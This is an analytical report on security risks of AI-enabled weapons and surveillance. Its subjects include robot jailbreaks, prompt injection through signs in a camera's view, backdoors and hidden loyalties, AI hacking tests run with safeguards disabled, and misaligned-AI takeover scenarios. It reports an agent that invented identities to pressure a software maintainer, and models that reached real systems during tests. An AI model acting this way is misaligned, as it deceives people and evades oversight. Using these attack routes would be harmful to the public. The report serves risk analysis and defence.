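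Acceptance tests are a poor defence against backdoors, since a well-made one leaves normal performance intact. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots that run on large AI models, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that success on ordinary tasks doesn't establish that a model is trustworthy. They also cite research on backdoors that survive further fine-tuning, so a buyer can't count on removing one by adapting the model to a new job.

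### Language models that plan a robot's actions

Some robots use a large language model to turn a request into a series of steps. Developers train such models to refuse dangerous requests, and jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model complies anyway. RoboPAIR (2024), an early demonstration, is a program that searches for such wording automatically. According to Liu and colleagues, it induced unsafe behaviour in both simulated and real robots. Nagaraja and colleagues note that it worked whether the attacker had full, partial or no inside knowledge of the system.

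An attacker can use a robot to cause harm only if the model accepts the request, the resulting plan fits the attacker's purpose, and the machine can carry it out. If these steps succeeded 90, 60 and 50 per cent of the time, the whole attack would succeed 27 per cent of the time. According to the survey, many attacks that succeed in the model's text output fail in the physical world, for example because the robot can't reach the object or a collision limit stops it. Studies that count an attack as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse therefore overstate the danger.

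For a weapon, jailbreaking matters mainly if the wrong person has access to the controls. An authorised operator can already order an attack, but someone with a stolen login might use a jailbreak to get past restrictions built into the planner.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't even need a login. *CHAI* (2025) examines attacks that use signs placed in view of a drone's camera. In one scenario, police use a drone to look for a missing patrol car. In another, a drone has to make an emergency landing and uses a model that handles both images and text to decide which of two roofs is safer. The attacker has put a sign on the crowded roof to convince the model to land there.

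The fault in such a case, according to the survey, is that the system treats text in the scene as an order. The camera works perfectly, and the model may read every word correctly. A filter for malicious language won't solve this, because "land here" is a harmless phrase on many roofs. The software has to keep track of where each piece of text came from and what that source is allowed to change.

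Nothing in the reporting on the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that it carried a language model, so it probably would not have followed instructions written on a sign. Command software is a more plausible target because it takes in text from strangers. If a language model summarised the reports that residents send to a system like Ukraine's Delta, an instruction hidden in one report might distort the summary for every commander who read it. Newer surveillance tools that search video by written description could face a similar problem if they treat text in the video as instructions.

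### Where each attack enters

The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 58 records of attacks up to August 15, 2026. It divides a robot into five layers and twelve attack surfaces, and it classifies each attack by the first part the attacker makes untrustworthy. A backdoor triggered by a painted symbol therefore counts as a supply-chain attack, even though the camera picks up the symbol. The numbers in the table add up to more than 58 because one attack can involve several surfaces.

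| Layer | Attack surfaces, with number of attack records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, data and components (16) | Poisoned documents; backdoors in robot models |
| Incoming information | User instructions (15); stored context and memory (2); signs and other meaningful objects (10); cameras and other sensors (29); the robot's record of its surroundings and position (4) | Jailbreaks; a sign on a roof; patches and patterned umbrellas |
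| Thinking and deciding | Internal reasoning (12); planning (17); commands and actions (29) | A patch designed to disrupt the model's reasoning |
| Infrastructure and cooperation | Networks and outside services (6); messages between robots (4) | A false message from a compromised robot |
| Physical execution | Movement, stopping and availability (5) | An input that makes a robot freeze |

These counts reflect how much researchers have studied each surface, not how dangerous it is. Memory has only two records, yet a false entry there could influence many later tasks, whereas a misleading sign stops affecting the robot once it leaves. Of 61 records of defences, 46 cover commands and actions, where a final check can block an obviously dangerous movement but may approve a normal-looking action based on a forged fact.

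### Are such attacks worth the trouble in the field?

The sceptics' best argument is that attackers have easier options than mathematical attacks on the AI. Hartnett and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that ordinary cyber-attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker already inside the network. Jamming also requires no knowledge of the target's recognition model.

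RAND tested part of this argument on a program that identifies speakers, which was right 82 per cent of the time on average. A sophisticated adversarial alteration cut this to 70 per cent, but adding static cut it to 56, and slightly lowering the recording quality cut it to 32. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had designed the adversarial alteration to fool a transcription program instead. The test still shows that crude interference can do a lot of damage with little effort.

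Defenders can also adapt. In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar-image detector's score from 57 to 32. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56. An attack that relies on a fixed trick may therefore stop working soon after someone notices it. The RAND report estimates that a software update takes hours, while the time needed to discover the attack depends on luck and on how often people check the results.

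Bad weather may offer little protection against this attack. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog and other effects to their images, the designed roof pattern reduced the detector's confidence by 64 per cent, compared with 73 per cent without the effects. The simulated weather also hurt the defender, lowering the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 34 with no patch present. Real weather may give different results.

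Using several sensors is a stronger protection, since a printed pattern that disrupts a camera's image recognition won't affect radar. How well this works depends on how the software combines the sensor data. Multiple sensors help an expensive air-defence system more than a cheap attack drone that finds its target with a camera alone.

Jamming has little effect on a drone that has no radio link and navigates by stored pictures, which strengthens the case for using an adversarial pattern against it. Even so, smoke, nets or an ordinary decoy may be cheaper than a pattern that took weeks to design. An adversarial pattern is most useful when an attacker needs to fool the software without alerting people nearby, for example to walk past a guarded camera in ordinary-looking clothes.

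Most of the sceptics' objections don't apply to poisoning. Distance, camera angle and weather matter little when the attacker has corrupted the model before it reaches the field, and the RAND report didn't test this route. The attacker must first gain access, which is difficult. The Quantum Systems case suggests that attackers can reach a military supplier's software, although that intrusion reportedly involved ordinary malware. An attacker with such access might still prefer to put a backdoor in a recognition model, because engineers can't work out what a model is meant to do by reading its millions of weights, as they can with code.

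The experiments show that attacks can transfer to models the attacker has never seen, and that success on image files does not reliably predict success outdoors. They do not show whether a well-funded army could hide a vehicle from a current military system. None of the tests used a weapon, and the overhead tests used publicly available detectors and cameras that were rarely more than about 120 metres away.

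## What can go wrong without an attacker?

Air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft and a passenger plane without an attacker misleading them. Such accidents belong in a threat model because they show what an attacker could provoke. If stray interference once put a false missile on a screen, someone may be able to put one there on purpose. Accidents can also hide an attack, since investigators who have seen many malfunctions tend to suspect another. An attack often has to get past the same safeguards that fail in accidents, such as the cancellation message the principal overlooked in the Baltimore County school case.

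### The Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers classify whatever its radar tracks. Its crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, explains how it happened.

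The Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq.

The battery then sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer. The ground crew had tested its IFF equipment before the flight, but the equipment had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have displayed the fault. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used.

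The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when its path changed, but the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. They also couldn't see the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

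### A missile that didn't exist

Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a different sequence of errors. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot batteries stayed on standby to prevent automatic firing. One battery then falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare, but it was in automatic firing mode and launched at once. The operator either didn't know about this mode or forgot it under pressure.

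Investigators never established why the missile hit the F/A-18. It may have found the jet with its own sensor after flying towards a target that wasn't there.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. Those two shootdowns were still 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a system that rarely errs will direct a large share of its engagements at friendly aircraft.

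The board found that a largely automatic system, whose operators were trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board (ADST, *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655*, 2014). The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data recordings and the crew's testimony.

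The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator selected the new aircraft on the display, but for almost 90 seconds the IFF equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport. It picked up a military reply, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced that the new aircraft was an F-14 fighter, although the airliner was sending a civilian code throughout.

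The ship radioed warnings that didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The pilots, busy with the climb, probably weren't listening to that frequency. A crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending, and three others believed the same, although the ship's computer showed a steady climb. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. The first missile hit the airliner at 13,500 feet (about 4,100 metres) while it was still climbing.

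Medical specialists advising the investigators suggested that stress had led a crew member to unconsciously distort the data to fit an expected attack, a distortion the report calls "scenario fulfillment". Intelligence had warned of a possible Iranian attack around the July 4 holiday. The captain of the USS *Sides*, another American ship nearby, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

The investigation is more reliable on the altitude, which the computer recorded, than on blame, because the US Navy was investigating its own crew. It found no culpable conduct and assigned part of the responsibility to Iran. According to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, the Iranian government holds that the United States shot the airliner down recklessly and illegally.

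The first official account repeated the crew's mistake. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Anyone looking for signs of an attack in the first days after such an incident may be working from the same false information that caused it. Without the recordings, investigators would have struggled to rule out a fault or tampering in the ship's computer.

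### The *Gettysburg* in the Red Sea

On December 22, 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second one. Janes reports no serious injuries. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

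The shift that took over while the jets were returning didn't know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the crew overestimated the accuracy of the displays they relied on, and that the ship had reduced its radar coverage shortly before to let a helicopter land. The Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake.

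### Software, data, procedure and trust

Several kinds of fault contributed to these accidents, and each needs a different repair. The table also shows how an attacker might produce the same result.

| Kind of fault | Example | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Software or design error: the system does the wrong thing with correct data | Patriot's missile criteria also fit a descending jet | Loosen the criteria through a tampered update |
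| Bad data: the system works correctly on false information | Interference appears as a ballistic missile | Feed the radar or network a false target |
| Faulty procedure: people leave out a check or don't pass on a warning | The *Gettysburg*'s new shift doesn't know about the IFF fault | Strike during a shift change or a known outage |
| Automation bias: people accept the machine's output too readily | The Patriot crew accepts that the Tornado is a missile | Alter only what the display shows |

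Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. John Hawley, an Army researcher whom Scharre quotes, described it among Patriot crews as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". That description may be a little unfair to the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had a minute to decide, no link to the wider air picture and an IFF check that seemed to confirm the computer's answer, so even a more sceptical crew would have had little basis for doubt.

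On the *Vincennes*, the crew made the opposite mistake. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Telling crews to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado but wouldn't have saved the airliner. Both crews needed a quick way to check claims against an independent source. After the loss of Flight 655, Crowe suggested that the ship's large displays should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

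An attacker could exploit a crew's expectations as well as its trust in the screen. A false intelligence warning alone might lead a crew to expect an attack and mistake a harmless aircraft for a threat.

### How much damage before someone stops it

Scharre argues that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on its "damage potential", the harm it could do after it begins to fail and before a person can stop it. That harm depends on the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long people take to notice the failure and act. An autonomous weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, whereas one that waits for approval before each shot gives its operator a chance to stop it after the first mistake.

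Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw that made them misidentify friendly radars, the Harpy would be more likely to come across one. A drone with that flaw and several missiles could attack one friendly radar after another.

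A fault also causes more wrong engagements when more identical units share it. If *n* faulty units each make *r* wrong engagements an hour, and people take *t* hours to notice and stop them, the total is *r* × *n* × *t*. With invented figures of two wrong engagements an hour and half an hour to notice and stop them, one faulty unit makes one wrong engagement and fifty make fifty.

This calculation assumes that all 50 units start failing at the same moment, keep failing at the same rate and stop together. They also need enough ammunition and enough wrong targets within reach. If only ten of them encounter the conditions that trigger the fault, the total falls to ten. If the operators notice within three minutes, it falls to five even with all 50 units failing. (How likely so many simultaneous failures are is a separate question.)

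For small attack drones, the time it takes to stop further launches may matter most. A drone with one warhead and no radio, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, can hit only one wrong target, but its owner may not learn what it hit. If an army launched 100 such drones a day and took three days to discover a fault they all shared, it would have launched 300 faulty drones.

The Patriot accidents give Scharre's argument some support. People authorised the shot at the Tornado and then put the batteries on standby, which may have prevented a longer series of shootdowns. But human control was still imperfect, because the standby order didn't save the F/A-18 pilot.

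### Identical units fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw or event disables many units, or disables a system and its safeguard together. Scharre reports that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. The jets ran the same software and met the same untested condition at about the same time, so having eight of them gave no protection against the fault.

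Testing can't find every such flaw. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code in rigorously tested software. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody could be sure which ones were.

A single event can defeat both a system and its backup. In the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. On a smaller scale, one late shipment may have caused two safeguards that looked independent to fail, contributing to the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture, and the British inquiry thought the lack of equipment might also have made it harder to get the missing IFF codes.

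Armies train people to behave alike, so soldiers can share a weakness much as identical machines do. Every Patriot crew that had learned to fire early and trust the software shared one. Scharre argues that people, unlike identical machines, differ enough that thousands of them are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, but this is true only to a degree when they have had the same training.

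### When two automatic systems meet

Two systems can also cause harm together even when each works as its designers intended. Suppose one army's guns aim their radar at any drone that comes within ten kilometres, and another army's drones fire at any radar aimed at them. Neither rule starts a fight on its own, but if the wind blows a drone across the ten-kilometre line, a gun aims its radar at the drone, the drone fires, and the remaining guns fire back.

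A day after the loss of the Tornado, a friendly Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired, destroying the radar but killing no one. A person made the decision to fire, but an automatic self-defence rule could have produced the same result faster.

Vignard's warning of a "flash conflict" rests on a comparison with stock markets, which Scharre develops in more detail. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Official investigators first blamed a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours to sell, and other automatic traders that reacted to it. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a trader in London of manipulating the market with trading programs. Five years after the crash, the authorities still couldn't clearly separate accident from attack, even though stock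 trades are recorded far better than events on a battlefield.

The comparison has limits. Exchanges now stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that no referee can call a pause in a war. Nor can a mistaken attack be undone the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. But weapons have to travel and can run out of ammunition, so a chain of reactions among drones would probably be slower than one among trading programs and might end sooner. The crash shows that competing automated systems can make each other's behaviour worse, but not how likely a war is to start that way.

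### People make lethal errors too

Defenders of automation can point to the same accidents. People took part in the decision to fire in every shootdown described here, and on the *Vincennes* the computer had the correct altitude when the crew got it wrong. Friendly fire also remains common. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites US congressional research that attributes the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026 to friendly fire. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (Scripps News, 2026). Whether these losses count for or against automation depends on how a person or a machine decided to fire.

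Automation can prevent some of these errors. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, tracks friendly aircraft and automatically creates a no-fire zone around each one. Scharre thinks it does this more precisely than a person could. An operator still confirms each target, so a person can use judgement when something unexpected happens. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used such judgement when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

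Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one that people control. The disagreement is about how to weigh rare, large failures against frequent, small ones. Suppose weapons under human control make ten separate wrong engagements a year, while an autonomous fleet fails once every five years but makes 50 wrong engagements in half an hour when it does. Both average ten a year. An army might still prefer the separate mistakes, because it can learn from each one before the next, and because a neighbouring country could take 50 strikes in quick succession for the start of a war.

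## Who could carry out such an attack, and how has AI changed that?

An attacker needs a motive, access to the system, the skill to use that access and often the patience to wait for the right moment. Few people outside governments have had all four of the things needed to attack weapons. AI has made the skill much easier to acquire, but it has done less to provide access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

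### Classes of attacker

| Attacker | Usual goal | Access | Skill | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Winning a war, spying, deterring enemies | Can buy, bribe, intercept or capture what it needs | High | Years |
| Armed group | Killing particular enemies, avoiding surveillance | Radio range, captured equipment, hired hackers | Uneven | Months or years |
| Criminal group | Money | Whatever it can reach over the internet | High on office computers, low on weapons | As long as it pays |
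| Insider | Money, grievance, belief, or fear of a blackmailer | A valid login or the machine itself | Little needed | Can wait for an opportunity |
| Supplier | Money, or service to a state | The product before delivery | High on its own product | The life of the product |
| AI system | A task someone set, or a goal nobody intended | Whatever its user or a break-in provides | High on ordinary networks | Limited by computing costs |

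State-linked hacking groups differ in their aims and methods, even when they work for the same country. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) profiles five groups that analysts link to governments. Two of them, APT28 and Sandworm, belong to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. APT28 gathers intelligence aggressively, while Sandworm carries out destructive attacks, including on industrial control systems. APT29, which works for Russia's foreign intelligence service, may stay hidden in a network for a long time. A destructive group like Sandworm is the greatest threat to the crew of an anti-drone gun, while the owner of a camera network has most to fear from a quiet group like APT29.

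The classes of attacker also overlap. The Sinaloa cartel hired its hacker, and Israel acted as a supplier when it sold Hezbollah the exploding pagers. A criminal gang would earn little by making a gun misfire, but it might break into a drone manufacturer for ransom and then sell the access to a state. A defender therefore learns more by asking what access an attacker could obtain than by guessing who the attacker is.

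### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI agents can hack. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, AISI had reported that a model had for the first time completed a much easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

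*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. To succeed, the models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the company's research department. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

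The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results don't describe what the public versions would do, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly, which AISI had not intended. However, Zorz relays AISI's view that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

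If the model's true success rate on this network were 78 per cent or lower, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be at most about 5 per cent. But every run used the same network with the same setup error, so the results are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed elsewhere.

### Military networks

The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, so Zero Energy is much more like a drone manufacturer's office than the computer inside a drone. The result should worry a supplier like Quantum Systems more than a missile crew whose launcher has no outside connection.

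An AI agent can't send commands to a network that has no outside connection. Someone has to carry the malicious code in, perhaps a technician with an infected laptop, or a supplier has to build it in. AI could write the code or the message that deceives the technician, but the attacker still needs someone with access. However, few military systems are completely isolated, because weapons need updates and command software is designed to connect systems.

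Unusual hardware is a weaker protection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of challenges rated Hard in tests against real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated Elite. A weapon that few people outside its factory have examined may well belong in the Elite category, at least until an enemy captures one. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an Anthropic model also completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that moves machinery, in 3 of 10 tries.

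How a network is divided may matter more than what is on it. Balassone and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that sells AI security tools, ran 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, giving each defender half an hour to prepare. The attackers won all ten contests on a company network where an intruder could move easily between machines, but none of the ten on a network with strictly separated segments. One attacker on the segmented network did take over two machines, breaching a gateway after the defender's session had ended.

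The researchers call the segmented network "military", but it represents a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker was also an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had only about five and a half hours. The researchers believe more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of promising routes. Their earlier work gives some reason to doubt this, because without a defender, an AI attacker took over the whole segmented network in about 48 hours, compared with 4 for the company network. Segmentation at least slows an attacker down, which helps a lot if somebody uses the extra time to find the intruder.

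Active defenders failed to protect the company network and sometimes made things worse. In eight of the ten contests on that network, the attackers took over the defenders' monitoring tool and used it to control the monitored machines. An army that manages all its drone terminals with one such tool gives an intruder the same opportunity.

### Who gains most from AI

States already had skilled hackers, so AI mainly lets them attack more targets at once. An armed group or criminal gang may gain more, because AI can do the work of specialists the group could not recruit. How much such a group gains depends partly on which models it can use.

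OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, and ten independent attempts on GPT-6 Astra would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts are probably not independent, and OpenAI also monitors users and restricts accounts it considers risky.

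Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and no company monitors how people use them. According to TechInformed, government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks when someone directed it and gave it initial access. It got an average of 17 steps into a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

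Attackers are already using such tools. In July, *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that researchers had found AI identifying flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September.

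The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. So far, then, the visible effect of AI is more attacks of familiar kinds, which are a greater threat to a city with thousands of unpatched cameras than to a well-guarded missile battery.

AI may also make it harder to tell who attacked. Balassone and colleagues told their attackers to imitate particular state groups. On the company network, 55 to 80 per cent of the attackers' techniques appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating. A third party could use such imitation to make the hijacking of a weapon look like another country's work and provoke retaliation. The imitation was incomplete, since the real groups write custom malware and these attackers didn't. Intelligence agencies also have other evidence, such as reports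 from informants, but a government under pressure to respond within hours might not wait for it.

### Armies' own hacking agents

The US Army wants AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage programme at Army Cyber Command. One document, which the command circulated to potential contractors, describes agents that move through computer infrastructure on their own and identify and neutralise targets. Biddle doesn't report that the Army has used such agents.

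David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. This concern has some support. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. An agent that made the same mistake in a war might shut down a hospital's network instead of an air-defence radar.

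In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) predict that states will build cyber agents that threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because such threats deter enemies. A small country might even want an agent that would retaliate automatically if the country's leaders were killed. If such an agent escaped control and copied itself across the internet, its owner might never find every copy.

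Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. They respond to the claim that autonomous agents are too fragile by arguing that network traffic is easier to interpret than the physical world, and that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. Critics might also expect defenders to notice such a large program copying itself, but thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without timely detection. Finally, Dubber and Lazar consider a ban on these agents too hard to verify.

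The reply about size is the least convincing, because an AI model has to run as well as hide, and running a capable one takes expensive hardware whose owners may notice the load. Dubber and Lazar concede that running a model in pieces on scattered machines would be slow, but they treat this as an engineering problem. Their case for technical feasibility has become stronger since 2025. They considered independent decision-making in the last stage of an attack the weakest part of that case, and the Astra models have now completed a long attack unaided. However, Zero Energy gave the models a single narrow goal, which is much easier than planning the sabotage of a power grid. It also didn't test whether a model could copy itself or keep running while people hunted for it.

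### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed the cooperation of many others, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated forces could replace the people who might refuse, and would reject orders only if someone had built them to do so.

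The plotters would still have to control those forces, which officially answer to the state. One way is through a hidden loyalty, where someone who helps develop an AI system trains it to secretly serve a particular person. The system passes every test and works normally until that person needs it. This is a compromise by an insider or a supplier. Davidson and colleagues also worry about AI built to obey a head of state openly, but that is misuse by the owner. The plotters might not need most of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few units while the rest stood aside.

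The historical premise has good support, and experiments with backdoors show that a simple hidden behaviour can survive ordinary testing. A hidden loyalty would have to be far more flexible than a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The AI would need to work out what whoever it secretly served wanted in situations that nobody had foreseen, and conceal the loyalty for years. Nobody has publicly documented a hidden loyalty in a weapon. A model that only recognises propane tanks can't be loyal to anyone, so a hidden loyalty is more plausible in command software or an AI that plans operations.

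Such an attack could be hindered by armies buying from several suppliers, by conspirators talking, and by the need for soldiers to fuel, arm and repair the machines. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the first two obstacles. If AI does most of the work of developing new AI, a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to its successors, so one insertion at a leading company might spread to many products with very few people knowing. The dependence on soldiers is a stronger obstacle today, when even drones that choose their own targets need a launch crew. It would be somewhat weaker if armies kept large numbers of armed machines ready to go, because a coup can be over in days, before anything needs repair.

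### An AI that seizes weapons for itself

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The fear that such a system could escape human control is older than today's models. Dubber and Lazar trace it through the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who argued that an AI could be highly intelligent without being benevolent. The argument depends on four premises when applied to weapons and surveillance.

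| Premise | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| An AI may act against its developers' intentions | Agents have done so during tests | That it would keep pursuing such a goal for long periods |
| It could break into the systems it needs | Zero Energy; real systems reached during tests | That it could enter isolated or unfamiliar military systems |
| It would want weapons or surveillance | Behaviour in simulations | That a real system would seek power to avoid being switched off |
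| People couldn't regain control | No direct evidence | Nearly all of it |

The clearest evidence for the first premise comes from AISI's tests. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so it hadn't escaped. The agent was also taking part in a hacking test, so pursuing its assigned task too aggressively explains its behaviour at least as well as having a goal of its own.

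To support the third premise, Krueger cites simulations in which AI systems were willing to kill to achieve their goals. The reasoning is that an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody can shut it down, and that weapons and cameras would help it stop people who tried. But a model's choices in an invented scenario are weak evidence of what it would do with real weapons.

Dubber and Lazar make the best objection to the last premise, although they take the danger of AI seriously. They compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident, because a physical weapon soon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. Someone who fears a takeover can reply that an AI in control of command software wouldn't be limited to one platform. It could send false orders and false pictures to many crews, who would refuel the weapons for it, and it could use hacked cameras to see who was organising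 resistance. This is possible in principle, but the AI would depend on thousands of people who can telephone each other, and the deception would have to last until machines could do their work. A takeover looks much harder to stop in a world with automated factories and supply lines than it does today.

Experts take both dangers seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. On average, the experts saw a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. They also put the chance above 10 per cent for the concentration of power and for dangerous AI capabilities. A financial loss of $100 billion, about seven times the damage that Dubber and Lazar attribute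 to the two worms of 2017, was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these are not estimates of the chance of a coup or an AI takeover.

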